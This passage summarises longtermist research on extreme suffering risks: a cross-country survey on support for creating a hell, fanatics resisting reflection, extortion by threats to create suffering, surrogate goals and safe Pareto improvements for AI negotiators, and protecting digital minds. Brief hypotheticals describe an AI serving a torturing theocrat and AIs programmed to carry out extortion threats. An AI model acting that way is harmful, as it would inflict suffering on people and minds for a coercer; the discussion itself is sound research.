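Althaus and colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries about extreme punishment. They kept the answers of 1,084 people who passed two attention checks, said they had answered honestly, gave a plausible age and did not badly contradict themselves. For example, they dropped anyone who said that 80% of humanity deserved extremely happy lives and 50% deserved unbearable pain forever.

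Respondents rated their agreement with three statements on a seven-point scale. They also said how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and what share of humanity deserves such pain forever. The researchers were most concerned about people who agreed with a statement, chose "forever" for the duration, and put the share at 1% or more.

| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
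|---|---|---|
| If there is no hell, we should create one to punish evil people forever | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Combining the questions removed many careless or confused answers. In Pakistan, 51% agreed with creating a hell, but only 25% also chose "forever", and 10.5% met all three conditions. Someone who clicked at random would meet all three about 4% of the time, so random clicking alone is unlikely to explain the results. However, someone who always chose the most extreme answer would also meet all three.

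The researchers have several doubts about these results. People often rush through paid surveys, and some may have read the questions as asking only whether they disapprove of evil. Others may have seen hell as a deterrent that nobody would need to use. The samples were not nationally representative, and translation may have changed the meaning of some questions. The data from Pakistan were the least reliable, since only 13% of respondents passed the checks. The results changed little under stricter or looser checks, although the strictest version made respondents look somewhat less punitive.

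Supporters of creating a hell are not necessarily fanatics either. People who agreed that some texts or traditions are always right were more likely to support creating one, but the correlation was modest, at about 0.32. Support was also substantial in Britain and China, where most people are not religious. The authors know of no serious theologian who has called for building a hell, and think most believers would find the idea blasphemous.

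The survey suggests that people agree less about agony than they seem to, though we can't infer from it that one person in ten would torture anybody. Parfit noticed that some people who think suffering is bad make an exception for deserved punishment. That exception could become very large if a powerful group decided that most of humanity deserved to be punished.

### Why fanatics might resist reflection

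A long reflection works only if people are willing to change their minds. Many fanatics regard doubt as a sin or a betrayal, so they would try to protect their beliefs from it. Idealising people's values may not solve this problem. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to consider what people would want if they were more like the people they wished to be, but a fanatic may wish to be more obedient and less troubled by pity.

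Althaus and colleagues imagine the leader of a theocracy who gains control of a superintelligent AI in 2040 after a lifetime of ordering torture and executions. To learn the truth, he would have to accept that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. An AI trying to serve him might conclude that he would rather have the world changed to fit his beliefs. Parfit could say that this man's judgement is distorted and that he would think differently in ideal conditions, but even if that is true, nobody could make him enter those conditions.

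Yudkowsky hoped that anyone able to build such an AI would be humble enough to consult all of humanity. The authors answer that fanatics could steal the technology from more careful people. But they think even someone certain of being right might agree to learn more, expecting to be vindicated.

Fanatics are also difficult to bargain with. The Nazis wanted to eliminate Jews everywhere, so no division of territory could have satisfied both groups. Some fanatics object to so many things that almost any happy society would offend them. In the 1990s, for example, a strict religious study group in Saudi Arabia, some of whose members later joined al-Qaeda, banned the children's cartoon *The Smurfs*. Fanatics' threats also tend to be easier to believe than their promises, because a promise to help people they consider evil is not very convincing.

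### A permanent share of the future

Althaus and colleagues think fanatical movements are more likely to die out than to take over the world. Democracies produce about three quarters of the world's output, dogmatic governments make serious mistakes, and talented people often flee them. They also worry about an outcome in between, where fanatics keep a small part of the universe forever.

Popular protest has not overthrown the most totalitarian regimes. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies removed Hitler and the Khmer Rouge. A regime with AI police and soldiers would be even harder to overthrow from within. Outsiders might be unable to help if star systems are easy to defend, and even if they could help, they might not try very hard. North Korea's economy is only about $30 billion a year, but much richer countries have not closed its prison camps, partly because an attack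 could start a terrible war.

If everyone received an equal share of the universe, as MacAskill once suggested, fanatics would get territory without having to seize it. If a billion galaxies were within reach and one person in 1,000 wanted to use their share to punish imagined enemies, those people would together own a million galaxies. An equal division would therefore need at least one rule that applied everywhere, against creating or keeping beings in order to hurt them.

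A ban on torture would also be safer than excluding fanatics from decisions altogether, because a government could easily use the word "fanatic" against peaceful believers or political opponents. Under a ban, officials would have to judge what people do instead of what they believe. The authors suggest that a society could listen to many kinds of people while limiting which outcomes it permits, and they warn that trying to disarm every fanatic, whatever the consequences, could cause a war.

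### Why people who care about suffering can be extorted

Someone who doesn't want to hurt anybody may still threaten to do so to gain something. In Forethought's example, Alice doesn't care about animals and Bob cares about them a great deal. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

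The same could happen with galaxies. Suppose Alice can fill one of her galaxies with suffering minds, which Bob would consider as bad as losing 50 of his own. She demands 20 of his galaxies to leave it empty. If Bob is sure she means it, he would rather give her the 20. If he cared only a tenth as much, he would refuse, so Alice gains from his concern. Bob can't make the same threat in return, because Alice doesn't mind if others suffer.

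Bob might reply that Alice is bluffing, since once he has refused, she would give up a galaxy and gain nothing by carrying out the threat. But she could bind herself in advance, for instance by programming an AI to carry it out. Forethought also mentions that groups might change their preferences to make their threats believable. Unbreakable contracts, which would help moral trade, would therefore also make extortion easier.

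If Bob could prove that he would never give in, Alice would have no reason to threaten him. Some governments refuse to pay ransoms to kidnappers for the same reason. But Alice may not believe him, or she may have bound herself before she learned of his policy. The threat may also tempt her even if it will probably fail, because she gains 20 galaxies if he gives in and loses only one if he doesn't. She gains on average if there is more than about a 5% chance that he will give in. If many people like Alice made such threats, most could fail, and each failure would leave a galaxy full of suffering.

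Existing laws only partly protect against threats. Most countries ban blackmail and threats of violence, but someone who demands money in return for not opening a legal factory farm may not be breaking any law. Forethought doubts that harmful threats would be easy to define objectively, and is unsure whether groups with different values would all accept a legal system that reliably prevented them.

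### How much harm a few threats could do

Suppose people use 99% of all resources well, and each unit used well adds 1 to the value of the future. They use the other 1% to carry out threats, and each of those units subtracts *w*. The total is

0.99 − 0.01*w*

and it reaches zero when *w* is 99. The table also shows the share of resources that would have to go to executed threats to cancel out everything good.

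| *w* | Total if threats use 1% of resources | Share that would bring the total to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.95 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 9% |
| 99 | 0 | 1% |
| 1,000 | −9.01 | 0.1% |

With MacAskill's weights of four to ten, threats on this scale would do serious damage but leave the future well worth having. However, *w* depends on both how much suffering matters compared with happiness and how much of each a given amount of resources can produce. If suffering matters ten times as much as happiness and takes a tenth of the resources to produce, *w* is 100 and the total falls just below zero. People who make threats have a reason to look for whatever causes the most harm for the resources used.

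The result also depends on how a moral view combines good and bad. Suppose that on a satiable view 1,000 units of good are enough for a nearly perfect future, and that the actual future contains a million units of good and 10,000 of suffering. Someone who subtracts the suffering from the good first gets 990,000, which is far more than enough. Someone who counts them separately would say that good beyond the first 1,000 units adds almost nothing, while all 10,000 units of suffering still count in full, because the happiness of some people does not cancel out the torture of others.

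Forethought worked out what this means for several kinds of moral view, assuming that people trade with each other and that a small but meaningful share of resources goes to carrying out threats.

| Moral view | Chance of a mostly great future |
|---|---|
| Satiable, subtracts bad from good first, and bad does not count much more than good | Likely |
| The same, but bad counts much more | Unlikely |
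| Satiable, counts good and bad separately, and the limit on bad is at least as large as the limit on good | Unlikely, with a total of zero at best |
| Satiable, counts them separately, and bad has no limit or a far larger one | Unlikely, and probably worse than nothing |
| Linear, and bad does not count much more than good | Uncertain, and unlikely unless other people's plans happen to suit it |
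| Linear, and bad counts much more | Unlikely |

Threats harm satiable views the most, and these views would otherwise gain the most from trade. Forethought recommends trying hard to prevent threats, even if that means giving up a lot.

Nobody has a good estimate of how many threats people would carry out. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied the subject in depth and that little has been published about it, partly because researchers fear giving people ideas. Even if threats never led to suffering, they could transfer resources from scrupulous people to ruthless ones, because those with the best values may be the least willing to make threats.

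### Making threats harmless

One proposed remedy is a surrogate goal, which Tobias Baumann of the Center on Long-Term Risk described in 2018. Bob would have an AI negotiate for him that objects to something harmless, such as a galaxy full of purple cubes, as strongly as Bob objects to a galaxy full of suffering. Alice could then threaten to make purple cubes instead, and nobody would be hurt if the talks failed and she carried out her threat.

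For this to work, the AI has to give in to threats about cubes at least as often as Bob would have given in to threats about suffering. Suppose Bob would have given in 70% of the time. If his AI gives in to threats about cubes only 50% of the time, Alice will do better by threatening suffering again. If it gives in 90% of the time, Bob loses more galaxies than he needs to. At 70%, he still gives up 14 galaxies on average, but the other 30% of cases end in cubes instead of suffering.

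Alice also has to believe that the AI really objects to cubes, and Bob has a motive to fake it. The AI would need to keep this strange goal even after learning much more about the world, and avoid wasting Bob's resources on preventing cubes that nobody had threatened to make. Some people who would never threaten to torture anyone might threaten to make cubes, so extortion could become more common. A surrogate goal also gives no protection against a fanatic, who wants the suffering itself.

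The computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed a more general idea, the safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this holds however the negotiations would have gone, so the parties can agree to the improvement without predicting the outcome.

For example, two powers might send AI systems to bargain over a star system, knowing that they will go to war if the talks fail. They could tell both AIs to bargain exactly as they otherwise would. If the talks fail, the AIs estimate who would have won the war, and that side takes the star system without fighting. This doesn't change the outcome of successful talks, and if the talks fail, the same side wins without anyone dying.

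This guarantee depends on both AIs behaving as if a failed negotiation would still mean war. If they realised that failure would now do less harm, they might take a harder line and reach fewer compromises. Each power would need to check the other's instructions, and the loser would have to accept the verdict even when it might prefer to fight. Powers that could verify so much about each other might also be able to agree not to make threats at all. These methods are probably most useful where rivals can inspect each other's AI systems but cannot agree on a common law.

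### Suffering that the majority does not count

Most suffering that humans cause to animals involves neither hatred nor threats. Almost nobody who buys chicken wants the bird to suffer, yet people slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, according to Forethought. In less than a day and a half, the number of chickens killed matches the number of people who died in all 116 mass killings counted by Althaus and colleagues, although a chicken's death may matter far less than a person's.

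The authors call factory farming arguably the greatest moral catastrophe of the present, though they left it out of their historical comparison. They expect deliberate harm to become more important as technology improves, because people who like chicken could switch to meat grown without animals, while someone who wants to make others suffer would only find it easier. Better technology may spare chickens, but it can also create new victims, such as digital workers that suffer because nobody designed them not to. Someone indifferent to that suffering has no reason to accept even a slightly slower or more expensive worker to prevent it.

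Deliberate cruelty is likely to cause more suffering per unit of resources than indifference, because the person responsible is trying to cause it, but indifference could involve far more resources. If fanatics used 0.1% of all resources, and each unit did 1,000 times as much harm as a well-used unit does good, the total harm would equal the good that all resources would do if used well. An indifferent industry that used 20% of resources would do the same total harm if each unit did only five times as much harm as a well-used unit does good. Nobody knows the real numbers, so it would be a mistake to guard against only one of these dangers.

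Suffering caused by indifference is usually easier to prevent than suffering caused by malice. A fanatic who wants enemies to suffer may refuse any payment to spare them, while a company that doesn't care about its digital workers should accept any offer that covers the cost of treating them better.

### Buying protection for others

Suppose the world economy produces 1,000 units a year, and redesigning every digital worker so that none of them suffers would cost 1 unit. If the 1% of people who care about this receive an average share of the output, they have 10 units between them and could pay for the change with a tenth of their income. The other 99% would lose nothing and would not need to change their views about digital minds.

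If the change cost 50 units, the minority could not afford it. But some of the suffering would probably be much cheaper to prevent than the rest. Tomasik describes a compromise in which a company greatly reduces its use of suffering robots but keeps them for its most important work, and compares this to disputes over animal testing. If four fifths of the suffering came from barely profitable uses, the minority might be able to end those uses for 5 units.

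People who care about a problem can also put it to a vote instead of paying to fix it. In 2018, about 63% of California voters supported a law requiring more space for hens, pigs and calves. Only a small fraction of Americans are vegetarian, so most of those voters presumably kept eating meat. A committed minority put the measure on the ballot, and enough people who cared a little were willing to accept somewhat higher prices. A majority that ignores a problem may still agree to a cheap solution if someone else proposes it.

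Buying protection can encourage people to create more victims, much as paying a ransom can encourage more kidnapping. Forethought mentions that someone can buy a caged bird to set it free. In parts of Asia, where some Buddhists release birds to earn merit, traders catch wild birds to sell to them. Likewise, a company might design workers that suffer if it expects someone to pay for better ones. Buyers could reduce this risk by paying for a law or a permanent design standard rather than for each victim, and by refusing to compensate anyone who started the practice after the offer.

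The buyers must also be able to tell whether the protection works. Anyone can see whether a hen has room to spread her wings, but a company might train its digital workers to say they are happy without making them happier. Members of the minority may also each hope the others will pay. If only a tenth of them contributed, that tenth would have to give everything it had to raise the 1 unit.

### Whether near-unanimity would remove the danger

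People who would never agree on an ideal future could still agree to ban the worst treatment. A total utilitarian, a Christian and a deep ecologist could all support a law against creating minds in order to torture them. If governments could enforce such a law everywhere, it would not need near-unanimous support. Without that enforcement, a great deal of suffering would be possible even if almost everyone supported the law, because 8,000 dissenters with equal shares could do what they liked in their 1,000 galaxies.

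Wider agreement that suffering is bad would help more with threats to cause it. If Alice came to care about suffering as much as Bob does, carrying out her threat would hurt her too, so he would have less reason to believe her. But a single group that still didn't care could threaten everyone else, and more people would be willing to give in than before.

When suffering results from indifference, the effect of near-unanimity depends on what people agree about. If nearly everyone came to care about digital minds, they could end even the kinds of suffering that were too expensive for a minority to prevent. If nearly everyone wrongly concluded that digital minds cannot suffer, the victims would be worse off than in a divided world, because the few people who still cared could be too few to pay for protection. In the example where protection costs a thousandth of the world's output, a minority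 of 1% could pay for it ten times over, but a minority of one in a million would have only a thousandth of the money it needed.

A shared error of this kind would also be hard to discover. Few people would fund research into a question they considered settled, and companies could keep producing minds that never complained. One precaution would be to pay some researchers to keep looking for signs of suffering and to give them access to the minds. A limit on the number of digital minds would give those researchers time to study the first few thousand of each new kind before companies made billions of them.
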